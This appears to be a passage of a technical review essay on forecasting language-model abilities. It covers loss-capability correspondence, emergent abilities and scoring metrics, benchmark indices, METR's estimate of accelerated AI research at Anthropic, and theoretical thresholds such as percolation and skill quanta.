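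The clearest comparison was between two models of the same size, one trained normally and the other with a method meant to damage its later performance without changing its loss. Their losses were 3.204 and 3.206, but accuracy on one task was 89.9 percent for the normal model and 83.1 percent for the other. A lookup table containing the exactly correct probabilities had the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but reached only 71.2 percent. Two models can therefore make nearly identical predictions about text even though one has more useful internal representations than the other.

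Du and colleagues reply that these differences arise when a model is close to the lowest possible loss, and that large language models are far from it. They also tested their own models by prompting them, without the further training that Liu and colleagues used. Both points weaken the objection, but it still stands because models could get closer to the lowest loss in future, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching it on real text is currently too expensive. Unusual training methods may also break the correspondence. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite one that deepens a network during training and changes how its loss relates to its accuracy.

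A more complete coarse description might also include flatness, which Liu and colleagues propose as a measure of how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. On another of their tasks, the normal model scored 55.7 percent and the deliberately damaged one 50.2 percent, and the loss was more than twice as sharply curved around the damaged model's weights. Loss may predict capability so well in practice because ordinary training methods lead to similarly flat solutions. If so, knowing the loss is enough only for models trained in the usual ways.

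### Finding the loss at which an ability appears

Even if loss and ability corresponded exactly, a forecaster would not know beforehand which loss goes with which ability. On eight of Du and colleagues' twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a school mathematics test), models of all three sizes scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Du and colleagues therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack.

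With a fixed amount of data, Du and colleagues write the loss as *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^*α*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *L*∞, *N*₀ and *α* are constants. If an ability appears below a loss threshold *η*, a model needs at least *N*₀(*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*) parameters to have it. If, for example, *L*∞ is 1.7 and *α* is 1/3, lowering the threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 raises the required size from 8*N*₀ to 15.6*N*₀, so a small error in the threshold can nearly double the estimated size at which the ability appears.

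A developer also has to know the threshold before using the formula. If a model with a loss of 2.4 still scores at chance, its developer cannot tell from those scores whether it will start to improve at 2.2, at 1.9 or never. Du and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can predict all abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss. The developer cannot assume that the threshold is 2.2, because that figure depends on the tokenizer and the training text.

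But once one model has passed a threshold, its developers can forecast when others trained on the same text will pass it. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model took about an eighteenth of the computing power used to train the 32-billion-parameter one. Developers can therefore test for an ability early by training a small model for an unusually long time, provided its loss gets low enough. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) provides further evidence from small models that had to recognise and continue a sequence they had already seen. Larger models acquired the ability after fewer training examples, but for one part of the task it appeared at a loss of about 0.065 in every model. In another comparison, it appeared in the smallest model at a loss about 0.02 higher than in the others.

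Scores on many tests do not follow a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 percent. Scores on the other 28 jumped suddenly, changed direction, showed no trend, were very noisy or fell as models improved. Some sudden jumps depend on the scoring method, and chance differences between training runs can add noise.

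The result can also depend on details that seem unimportant. On a question-answering test called CoQA, models trained on the RedPajama collection reached better scores sooner than models trained on C4 when researchers measured loss on C4 text. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 appeared better. On another test, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in a second study with a different setup.

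The 39 percent is the share of tasks in one collection that closely fit one family of formulas, so it is not an estimate of how many abilities can ever be forecast. Lourie and colleagues note that the problem may lie in current methods. Irregular scores are also compatible with the perplexity-capability correspondence. If every model's score on some test fell as loss dropped from 3 to 2.5, then rose as loss dropped further, loss would still determine the score, but a forecaster who had seen only the falling part would wrongly expect the next model to score lower.

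A single average also discards information that could improve forecasts. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is better at predicting numbers and the other at predicting names. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast a language model's test scores from its scores during the first fifth of training and its losses on 256,000 separate tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points. A standard formula based on the average loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss.

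They also trained a version that used the average loss and past scores, and another that used past scores alone. The version with the average loss did worse on eight of the ten tests for which they list results. So the average loss did little or nothing to improve on past scores for forecasting the rest of a run that had already started, although the separate token losses did help.

### Indices built from many benchmarks

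Forecasters can also build a coarse variable directly from test results. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues did this with observational scaling, a method that uses models others have already trained. They looked for a common capability axis behind public models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so that a few numbers could summarise many tests. Such an index does not require training losses, so it can compare models from developers who publish only scores. But it can include a new ability only after some models have begun to show it on a test.

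Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used several thousand public models to forecast the best score that developers can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. Most of the models had gone through post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or solve problems. For each amount of compute, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that only 2 percent of models exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this boundary using models from one period, then checked it against models from the next.

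On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models that scored below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On difficult mathematics problems, the boundary kept rising as later developers got higher scores from the same compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 10²⁴ operations of pretraining compute can solve 54 percent of these problems. That estimate applies to the training methods available when they collected the data, and would be too low for a better method.

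The stability on the other four benchmarks is useful evidence, but only for a narrow kind of forecast. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models within the range of compute that older models had already covered, so the result does not show that the boundary can be extrapolated to much larger models. Taking compute into account also improved the forecasts only moderately. Across all six benchmarks, the average calibration error was 2.2 percentage points for the curve and 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. The boundary also gives only the best score developers can expect, and a particular model may score well below it.

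A model may show progress on a task before it can complete it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well candidate models predict each next token in worked solutions to difficult problems. A model that could not solve a problem might still assign a high probability to the crucial step when given the steps before it. The paper calculates 80 measures from these predictions, such as how often the model's top prediction matches the solution, with extra weight on rare words.

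They combined these measures to rank 18 models on six tests of mathematics, science and programming. They chose the combination using known scores on four tests, then used it to predict the rankings on the other two. The combined measures reached a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement), whereas loss on general web text reached only 0.36. The 18 models came from six families and had different training data and post-training, so this result is consistent with the perplexity-capability correspondence, but it shows that loss is a poor guide to capability when those conditions differ.

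Rankings are also easier to forecast than scores. A developer choosing between two training sets needs to know only which one will produce the better model. Patel and colleagues ranked 25 training sets with about a ten-thousandth of the compute that direct testing needed to rank them equally well. They also forecast scores within a training run, with roughly half the error of existing methods when extrapolating to 18 times as much compute.

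### A trend that changed

An index can rise steadily for years without following a law, so its pace can change. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

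Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmark scores had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had previously risen by 10 points a year, a forecaster who fitted the earlier data perfectly and extended the trend for another year would have predicted a rise of 10 points instead of about 19.

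The trend changed because it had depended on how Anthropic did its research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI systems helping with the research, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. A forecast based on dates alone, or on dates and compute, would have missed this change.

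The size of the change is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, so even the lower estimates imply a faster pace than before. METR also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A scaling law based on model size and data is less affected by this problem than a trend over time, because it includes some of the causes. If developers trained more models with the old methods, the law could still predict their loss. But it would also need new constants if developers changed the training data or found a better architecture.

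### The case for a theory of coarse statistics

We could trust fitted curves more if we could explain why they hold and calculate where they stop holding. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory that could do this is forming, and they propose calling it learning mechanics. It would describe how training changes a network mainly through averages and other coarse statistics, much as mechanics describes fluids or gases.

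They give five kinds of evidence. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as deep networks without nonlinear steps. Other networks become easier to analyse as their width or depth grows without limit, much as a gas does when it has very many molecules. Simple laws, including scaling laws, fit many measurements of real networks. Researchers have worked out how some hyperparameters should change with a network's width, so developers can tune a small network and transfer the settings to a larger one. Finally, different networks often learn similar representations, which suggests that many details of their design don't matter.

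This view is more hopeful than that of Wolfram, who expects no such general theory. Simon and colleagues reject the common objection that neural networks are black boxes. They argue that nothing about training is hidden, whereas scientists who study most other complex systems have to infer the rules from observation. In their view the obstacle is complexity, and physicists have often dealt with complexity by finding coarse quantities that behave simply.

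Earlier theories failed to explain why deep networks work so well, so some people may doubt that such a theory is possible. Simon and colleagues point out that classical learning theory mostly sought worst-case guarantees, which were too weak to explain how networks behave in practice. Learning mechanics would instead make accurate predictions for typical cases and test them by experiment. Simon and colleagues answer the complaint that theory has little practical use by noting that scaling laws already help developers divide computing power between model size and data. They concede that most training methods came from trial and error, and that nobody has found a simple description of real training data.

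That last concession is serious, because training data has the largest effect on how loss relates to performance. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that predictions about neural networks usually hold only in closely related settings. A curve fitted to one training set may not apply to the next, whereas the law of gravity applies to both a falling stone and the Moon.

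Simon and colleagues want the theory to start from the basic rules of training, make testable numerical predictions and have clearly stated limits. They do not want it to describe everything, and compare a theory that did to a map as large as the world. They expect it to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of the networks that matter most in practice.

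## Sudden scores that follow from smooth changes in the parts

A score can jump even though everything that produces it improves gradually. In the simplest case, an answer counts as correct only if all of its tokens are right. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all ten are right |
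|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens, errors are independent, and each new model in a series makes half as many errors per token as the one before. The first two models get 80 and 40 percent of tokens wrong, so both score below 1 percent, and their scores alone show no trend to extrapolate. Someone who tracks the error rate would expect it to fall to 20, 10 and 5 percent in the next three models, and their scores to rise to about 11, 35 and 60 percent.

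In Bedau's terms, the score is a resultant property, like the shape of a circle, because anyone who knows *p* can derive it immediately. But the formula does not explain why *p* rises, so a forecaster still has to predict *p*, usually by extending a trend from smaller models.

### Measures that create jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the abilities Wei and colleagues had called emergent are sudden rises in score that follow from smooth improvement on each token. A model whose loss on each token of the correct answer is *ℓ* chooses the right token with probability e^(−*ℓ*), and gets an answer of *L* tokens right with probability about e^(−*Lℓ*). A smooth fall in loss therefore produces a steep rise in accuracy, especially for long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is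 an approximation, because tokens are not independent.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size when the answer had four or five digits. The improvement looked gradual when the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. The paper also used larger tests, because 100 questions can't distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero. On these tests, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if a model has the same independent chance of getting each token right.

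Schaeffer and colleagues also examined published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests. More than 92 percent of the abilities labelled emergent there appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only if the model's most probable option is the correct one. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead.

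Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in networks that process images. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and its error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also seemed to jump when they got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly. These experiments show that a measure can produce a jump, but not that measures produced every jump people have reported. The researchers say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

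The strong reading of the paper, that emergent abilities are an illusion, has not held up well. Berti and colleagues point out that the logarithmic scale on some of its graphs makes a rise in accuracy from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look smooth. They also find its test for jumps in BIG-Bench too strict. The test divides the total rise in a score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes, and counts only results above 100 as jumps. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent give a result of 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. Some jumps also remain under continuous measures, partly because of chance differences between training runs. But the paper established that a sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score does not by itself show that the rise was unpredictable.

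### Wrong options on multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests turned out to be harder to forecast than the 2023 argument suggested, because the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. On a question with four options, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 chooses correctly if each wrong option has a probability of 0.2, but not if one wrong option has the remaining 0.6.

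In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely models' scores on each question followed training compute, using five model families and twelve tests. On ARC Challenge, a school science test, the probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. That share fell to 40 percent when they measured the probability relative to the other options, and it fell further when they scored answers as simply right or wrong.

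Using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not restore the lost predictability, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, so a measure can remove a jump without making the score easy to forecast. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another can change an answer from right to wrong, and these changes need not cancel out.

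A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found some reason to think this possible, since the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the incorrect ones varied by orders of magnitude, and the paper left open whether anyone could extrapolate them. More recent forecasting methods often avoid this difficulty by using tests in which models write out their answers.

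### Skills that multiply

The same arithmetic applies to tasks that require several skills at once. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained the models on 5,000 pictures of circles and triangles, each red or blue and large or small. The training set contained only four of the eight combinations: large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles. The hardest test was to draw a small blue triangle, which differs from every training picture in at least two properties.

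Three classifiers estimated the probabilities that a generated picture had the right shape, colour and size, and the score was the product of the three. The models drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by their fourth pass through the training data, but they drew mostly red objects until about the tenth. They learned to draw small blue triangles only around the fortieth pass, when the score rose suddenly. If the probabilities are 1 for shape, 1 for size and 0.1 for colour, the product is 0.1, whereas the average is 0.7. Okawa and colleagues call the smooth progress of an average like this deceptive, because the model still can't do the task.

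They also give a simple formula for how fast combined abilities appear. Suppose that a model has the same chance *q* of learning each of *n* skills at every training step, and never forgets one. The probability that it has learned all of them by step *t* is

(1 − (1 − *q*)ᵗ)ⁿ

If *q* is 1 percent, the model has a 50 percent chance of having learned one skill by step 69, ten skills by step 269 and a hundred by step 495. The rise is also sharper with more skills: halfway to these steps, the probability of having learned them all is 29 percent for one skill and 5 percent for ten. The ability to do a task with many parts therefore appears later and more suddenly, but the delay grows more slowly than the number of parts.

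The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers defined the score as a product. The formula identifies colour as the skill that held the models back, but it could not have predicted when they would learn it. The results agreed only partly in a similar experiment with photographs of faces, where the properties were gender, hair colour and smiling. The models learned one new combination before they had mastered the combinations in their training data.

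Models can also fail to learn skills separately. In another experiment by Okawa and colleagues, the only small objects in the training set were blue triangles. When asked for small circles, the models drew small triangles, and further training with large blue triangles added did not help. The models had never learned size separately from shape, so a forecaster had no probability for size to multiply by the others.

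### What a forecaster has to know beforehand

Forecasting a score from its parts requires knowing what the parts are, how they combine and how each one improves. An average over the parts is often not enough. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of tokens right in ten-token answers, and an answer counts only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, the model scores 35 percent. If nine of the tokens are always right and the tenth is always wrong, it scores zero. If each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, it scores 90 percent.

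The choice of parts also affects what a smooth trend means. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, object that token edit distance ignores the structure of arithmetic. If a model is adding 10 and 11, the answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so both count as equally close to 21, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 by 10. Berti and colleagues make the same point with a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724, where one wrong digit produces an error of 7,000.

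This is a strong objection to treating a smooth change in edit distance as evidence that a model is gradually learning to add. It matters less for forecasting the share of exactly correct answers, since one wrong digit in any position makes an answer wrong. Even for that forecast, tracking each digit separately would be better, because some digits depend on carrying and may improve later than the rest.

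Researchers can also choose a smooth measure after seeing the results. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that, for the same task and models, one measure can create a jump and another can remove it. A quantity that rose smoothly before a jump may explain it, but finding that quantity afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have picked it beforehand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump remains under a different measure, prompt or selection of questions, since combining easy and hard questions in one score can also create an apparent threshold.

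A model can know every part of a task and still fail at the whole if combining the parts is a separate skill. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested this with Bash, a language for giving a computer commands, which can be chained together. Some of the tests used only chains for which the model wrote every command correctly when asked for each one separately. Multiplying the success rates for the separate commands would give a predicted score of 100 percent. But the model still got some of these chains wrong, and its accuracy on chains of four to six commands rose with further training. Early on, it answered about 70 percent of multi-step instructions with a single command. A forecaster would have needed to track how often this happened as well as the accuracy of each command.

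*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) considers a task in which a single error at any step means failure. Although the probability of getting a step right may change during a task, suppose it is a constant *p*. The model then has an even chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is about 7 steps if *p* is 0.9, 69 if it is 0.99 and 693 if it is 0.999. When *p* is high, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes this length about ten times greater. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this relation to explain why the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has grown exponentially while their error rate per step has fallen smoothly.

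When Sinha and colleagues tested models on such a task, *p* was not constant. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the models did not have to plan or use outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no errors fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per step, it would have taken about 69 turns to fall that far.

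One reason was that models made more errors when the conversation contained their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues showed this by inserting wrong answers into the conversation, which lowered accuracy on later turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. First-step accuracy is therefore a poor basis for forecasting performance on long tasks unless we also know how a model's mistakes affect its later answers.

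### Forecasts when nobody can list the parts

For many tests, nobody knows how to divide the task into parts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the probability that a model gives to a complete reference solution, and relates it to the share of mathematics problems the model solves. The paper uses checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

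The constants in the reference-solution law barely changed when it was fitted only to models with as little as a hundred-thousandth of the largest model's compute. Laws based on compute, or on model size and data, became stable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the largest. Even so, all the laws forecast the largest model's performance about equally well. To use the reference-solution law for a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster also has to predict the probability that model will give the reference solutions.

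They also let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 10 percent chance of solving a problem within 100 attempts, and is almost certain to solve it within 10,000. Repeated attempts can reveal progress that a single attempt would usually miss.

Another way to get a usable signal from weak models is to give them hints. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave a series of models varying portions of the worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, models trained with less than 10²² operations scored almost nothing. With half of the solution's words visible, even models trained with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7 percent. Revealing more of the solution affected scores in much the same way as using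 a larger model, so the researchers could fit a single S-shaped curve to both and use it to forecast scores without hints.

Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 percentage points. The actual score was 25.9 percent. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores predicted a score 13 points too low, and was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute. Across several families of models and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

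This is probably the best evidence so far that forecasters can predict a jump while smaller models still score near zero. But the method needs a test and usually reference solutions, so someone must already know which ability to look for and what counts as success. The GSM8K forecast also relied on a stronger model, which was given the solution and influenced the choice of each token. The main comparisons left out tests on which every model scored zero, so they do not show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

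## Thresholds calculated from the structure of the training data

Researchers who design the training data themselves know everything it contains. In a few such cases, they have derived how the onset of an ability depends on the data without first running the full system. Such a derivation can help explain why the ability appears where it does, whereas a curve fitted to smaller models can only extend a trend.

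### A language of entities and properties

Lubana and colleagues created an artificial language with 900 entities, which work like nouns, and 18,000 properties, such as "tall". They divided both equally into ten classes. A property can describe an entity only if the two belong to the same class, so a man can be tall but a telephone can't. Other rules fix the word order and which subjects and objects can go with each verb. The training text pairs each entity with only 15 percent of the properties in its class, so a network has to generalise to find the other valid pairs.

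The researchers trained a small transformer on freshly generated sentences to write sentences of its own, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences around given words. It began to write grammatical sentences within about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, its use of verbs went from almost always wrong to almost always right, and soon afterwards it got much better at unscrambling sentences that depend only on grammar and verbs. For several thousand more steps, its accuracy in choosing properties stayed slightly above the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes, and then it climbed to between 30 and 35 percent. The paper estimates that memorised pairs alone would have given at most 20 percent, so the network was also using valid pairs it had not seen in training. Measures that give partial credit also changed suddenly.

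Lubana and colleagues call a capability emergent if it meets three conditions. Performance on a task that needs the capability improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve this way together, and the network at that point learns a structure in the data, such as a grammar, that the tasks depend on. A jump that comes only from an all-or-nothing score would not qualify. The third condition is the most useful for forecasting, because someone who has identified the structure in one training run can test for it directly in another and expect the tasks that depend on it to improve at about the time the network learns it.

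### The percolation threshold

Lubana and colleagues offer a theory only for the rise in correct properties. They draw a graph that links each entity to every property it has been paired with in the training text. Suppose the text has linked "man" with "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" with "walk". A path then leads from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", so a network could treat "stoic" as a valid property of a lawyer even if the two were never paired in training. No path leads from "lawyer" to "ring", which is a property of telephones.

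At first the links form many small, separate clusters. Once enough links have appeared at random, most of the clusters quickly join into one very large one, which physicists call percolation. Lubana and colleagues propose that the network begins to generalise across a class when the links in that class percolate.

The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let |*E*| be the number of entities, |*K*| the number of properties, and *p* the probability that any given pair has a link. Someone who follows a link to a property will find about *p*|*E*| other entities linked to it, and each of those leads to about *p*|*K*| further properties. Every such round trip therefore multiplies the number of properties reached by about *p*²|*E*||*K*|. If this factor is below 1, the cluster soon stops growing, and if it is above 1, the cluster can keep growing until it covers much of the graph. The critical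 value is

*p*c ≈ 1/√(|*E*||*K*|)

Since there are |*E*||*K*| possible pairs, a large cluster forms once about √(|*E*||*K*|) of them have links.

| Entities | Properties | Possible pairs | Critical probability | Links at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1/100 | 100 |
| 100 | 400 | 40,000 | 1/200 | 200 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 160,000 | 1/400 | 400 |

With 100 entities and 400 properties, for example, the threshold is at an average of two links per entity and half a link per property, which multiply to 1. Quadrupling the number of properties only doubles the number of links required.

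If the network meets new pairs at a steady rate, the onset should therefore scale with the square root of the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues varied that number from 14,800 to 38,800, which should delay the onset by a factor of about 1.6. They found the exponent for each ability by finding the rescaling of training steps that made the curves for different languages line up.

| Ability | Measured exponent | Delay from 14,800 to 38,800 properties |
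|---|---|---|
| Grammar and use of verbs | 0 | None |
| Choosing valid properties | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| Unscrambling descriptive sentences | 1.5 | 4.2 times |
| The same, with 1,800 entities | About 2 | About 6.9 times |

The square-root law holds for choosing valid properties, and it still held when Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities. They also correctly expected no delay for grammar and verbs, which don't depend on the number of properties. But the law fails for unscrambling, where the exponent is 1.5 instead of 0.5, even though unscrambling a descriptive sentence also involves matching entities with properties. They have no explanation for this exponent, but suspect that the network's method of unscrambling interacts with other things it is learning.

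Even the successful prediction is about a ratio, so a forecaster would need to observe the onset in at least one language before using the formula to predict it in another. For the original language, the formula puts the threshold at about 4,000 pairs. Each training step used 128 sentences, roughly a quarter of which described an entity, so the network would have received 4,000 pairs within about 130 steps. The actual rise came thousands of steps later. One likely reason is that the network needs several exposures to a pair to learn it. Another is that percolation is an exact description only if the network can follow paths of any length. The evidence also covers less than a threefold range in the number of properties, and the paper introduces percolation to explain delays it has already reported.

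*From Approximation to Emergence* describes a different kind of threshold, in a simplified transformer that learns to solve a new problem from examples in its input. The model memorises the training problems if there are too few different ones, and otherwise learns a method that also works on new problems. Theorists can calculate this threshold exactly in the limit where the number of training problems grows in proportion to the number of variables in each.

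### Predicting later skills from the first

The parity of a row of bits is whether the number of 1s in it is even or odd. In a sparse parity problem, the answer is the parity of only a few of the bits, and the network has to learn which ones. Knowing only some of the relevant bits, such as two out of three, doesn't help to predict the parity.

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained networks on five such problems at once. Each input had 32 bits and a label showing which problem to solve, and the answer to each problem depended on its own set of three bits. They treat each problem as a skill. The skills' frequencies in the data follow a power law, with the *k*th most common skill appearing in proportion to 1/*k*^(*α*+1), where *α* was 0.6 in the main experiment.

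Their theory replaces the network with a much simpler model, which has every skill built in and only needs to learn how strongly to use each one. The strength of a skill is the product of two weights, one for each layer of the network. If *r*ₖ is the strength of skill *k* as a fraction of its final value, then after *t* training steps

*r*ₖ(*t*) = 1/(1 + (1/*r*₀ − 1)e^(−*c f*ₖ*t*))

where *r*₀ is the strength at the start, *f*ₖ is the frequency of the skill, and *c* is a constant that depends on the settings of the training rule. If a skill starts at a strength of 0.1 percent and *c f*ₖ is 0.01, it reaches 5 percent at step 396, 50 percent at step 691 and 95 percent at step 985. A skill that is a tenth as common follows the same curve ten times more slowly.

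The initial delay arises because each weight changes at a rate proportional to the size of the other. Both change slowly while they are small, then speed each other up as they grow. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* contrasts this with a model that has only one weight per skill, in which every skill improves fastest at the start and none appears suddenly. With two layers and very unequal frequencies, a common skill can be almost fully learned before a rare one has visibly begun to improve, so the skills hardly interfere. The paper suggests that this lack of interference is why a model with built-in skills can describe a network that has to discover them.

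Discovery slows the network down, and Nam and colleagues corrected for this by calibration. They trained a two-layer network on a single skill and found that the formula fitted if learning was 22 times slower than in the simple model. With the same correction, they correctly predicted roughly when each skill would appear in a network learning all five. They calibrated the amount of data in the same way. The single-skill network needed about 800 examples, so a forecaster can estimate the total number of examples needed for each of the five skills by dividing 800 by that skill's frequency.

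| Skill | Share of the training data | Onset time relative to the first skill | Total examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4,100 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 7,800 |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 | 12,400 |
| 5 | 5% | 13.1 | 17,700 |

A third calibration, for network size, gave four hidden neurons per skill. This prediction was the least reliable, because some networks used their few neurons for a rare skill instead of a common one. The real networks also took longer than the formula predicted to perfect a skill after its onset. In a transformer trained on the same kind of task, the onset times followed the predicted power law, although Nam and colleagues did not study that case in depth.

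This result is stronger than the percolation model's because it gives the onset itself, not only how the onset shifts. It also allows a kind of forecast that people often call impossible. While a network still has no measurable ability at the fifth skill, researchers can calculate when it will acquire that skill from the skill's frequency and a small experiment on a different skill. But the calculation is this simple because each input involves exactly one skill, all the skills are equally hard, and learning one doesn't help with another.

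### Smooth loss as a sum of many jumps

Eric Michaud and colleagues introduced the task that combines several parity problems, and in 2023 they used it to explain how abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. They proposed that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills, which they called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it acquires the most frequently useful ones first. It acquires each quantum suddenly, but the loss falls smoothly because it is an average over all of them.

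*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives the derivation. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta still makes errors on all the rarer ones. If the frequencies follow the same power law as before, adding up those of the rarer quanta gives a remaining loss proportional to *n*^(−*α*). If *α* is 0.6 and a model has learned 100 quanta, learning the next one lowers the remaining loss by only about 0.6 percent. This drop would be hard to notice, even if the model's score on a test of that one skill changed dramatically.

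The account predicts the exponents of the scaling laws. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the number of parameters, and the remaining loss falls with exponent *α*. A model also needs a certain number of examples of each quantum, and rare quanta appear so seldom that *n* grows only as the amount of data to the power 1/(*α* + 1), which gives data a smaller exponent of *α*/(*α* + 1). With *α* = 0.6, halving the remaining loss takes about 3.2 times as many parameters or 6.3 times as much data. Training again on the same text doesn't help, because it contains no new examples of rare skills. Nam and colleagues derive the same exponents from their model, along with the constant factors in the scaling laws.

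A forecaster can't work backwards from a smooth loss curve and conclude that a model is acquiring quanta. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós et al., 2026) cites work in which the loss follows a power law although the training data contains no explicit power law.

### Combinations of skills

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises Michaud's account for treating quanta as independent of one another, although most real tasks need several skills together. It points to a theory of skill combinations by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, also from 2023. In their theory, each piece of text draws on several skills, and a fall in the loss implies that a model is improving both at single skills and at groups of *k* skills.

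*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) describes Arora and Goyal as predicting the largest number of skills, *k*, for which the error rate stays below a chosen limit. If errors are independent and the limit is 20 percent, halving the error rate for each skill from 2 to 1 percent raises *k* from 11 to 22, just as it would double the length of a task that allows no errors. Since *k* grows steadily as the model improves, there is no threshold to calculate.

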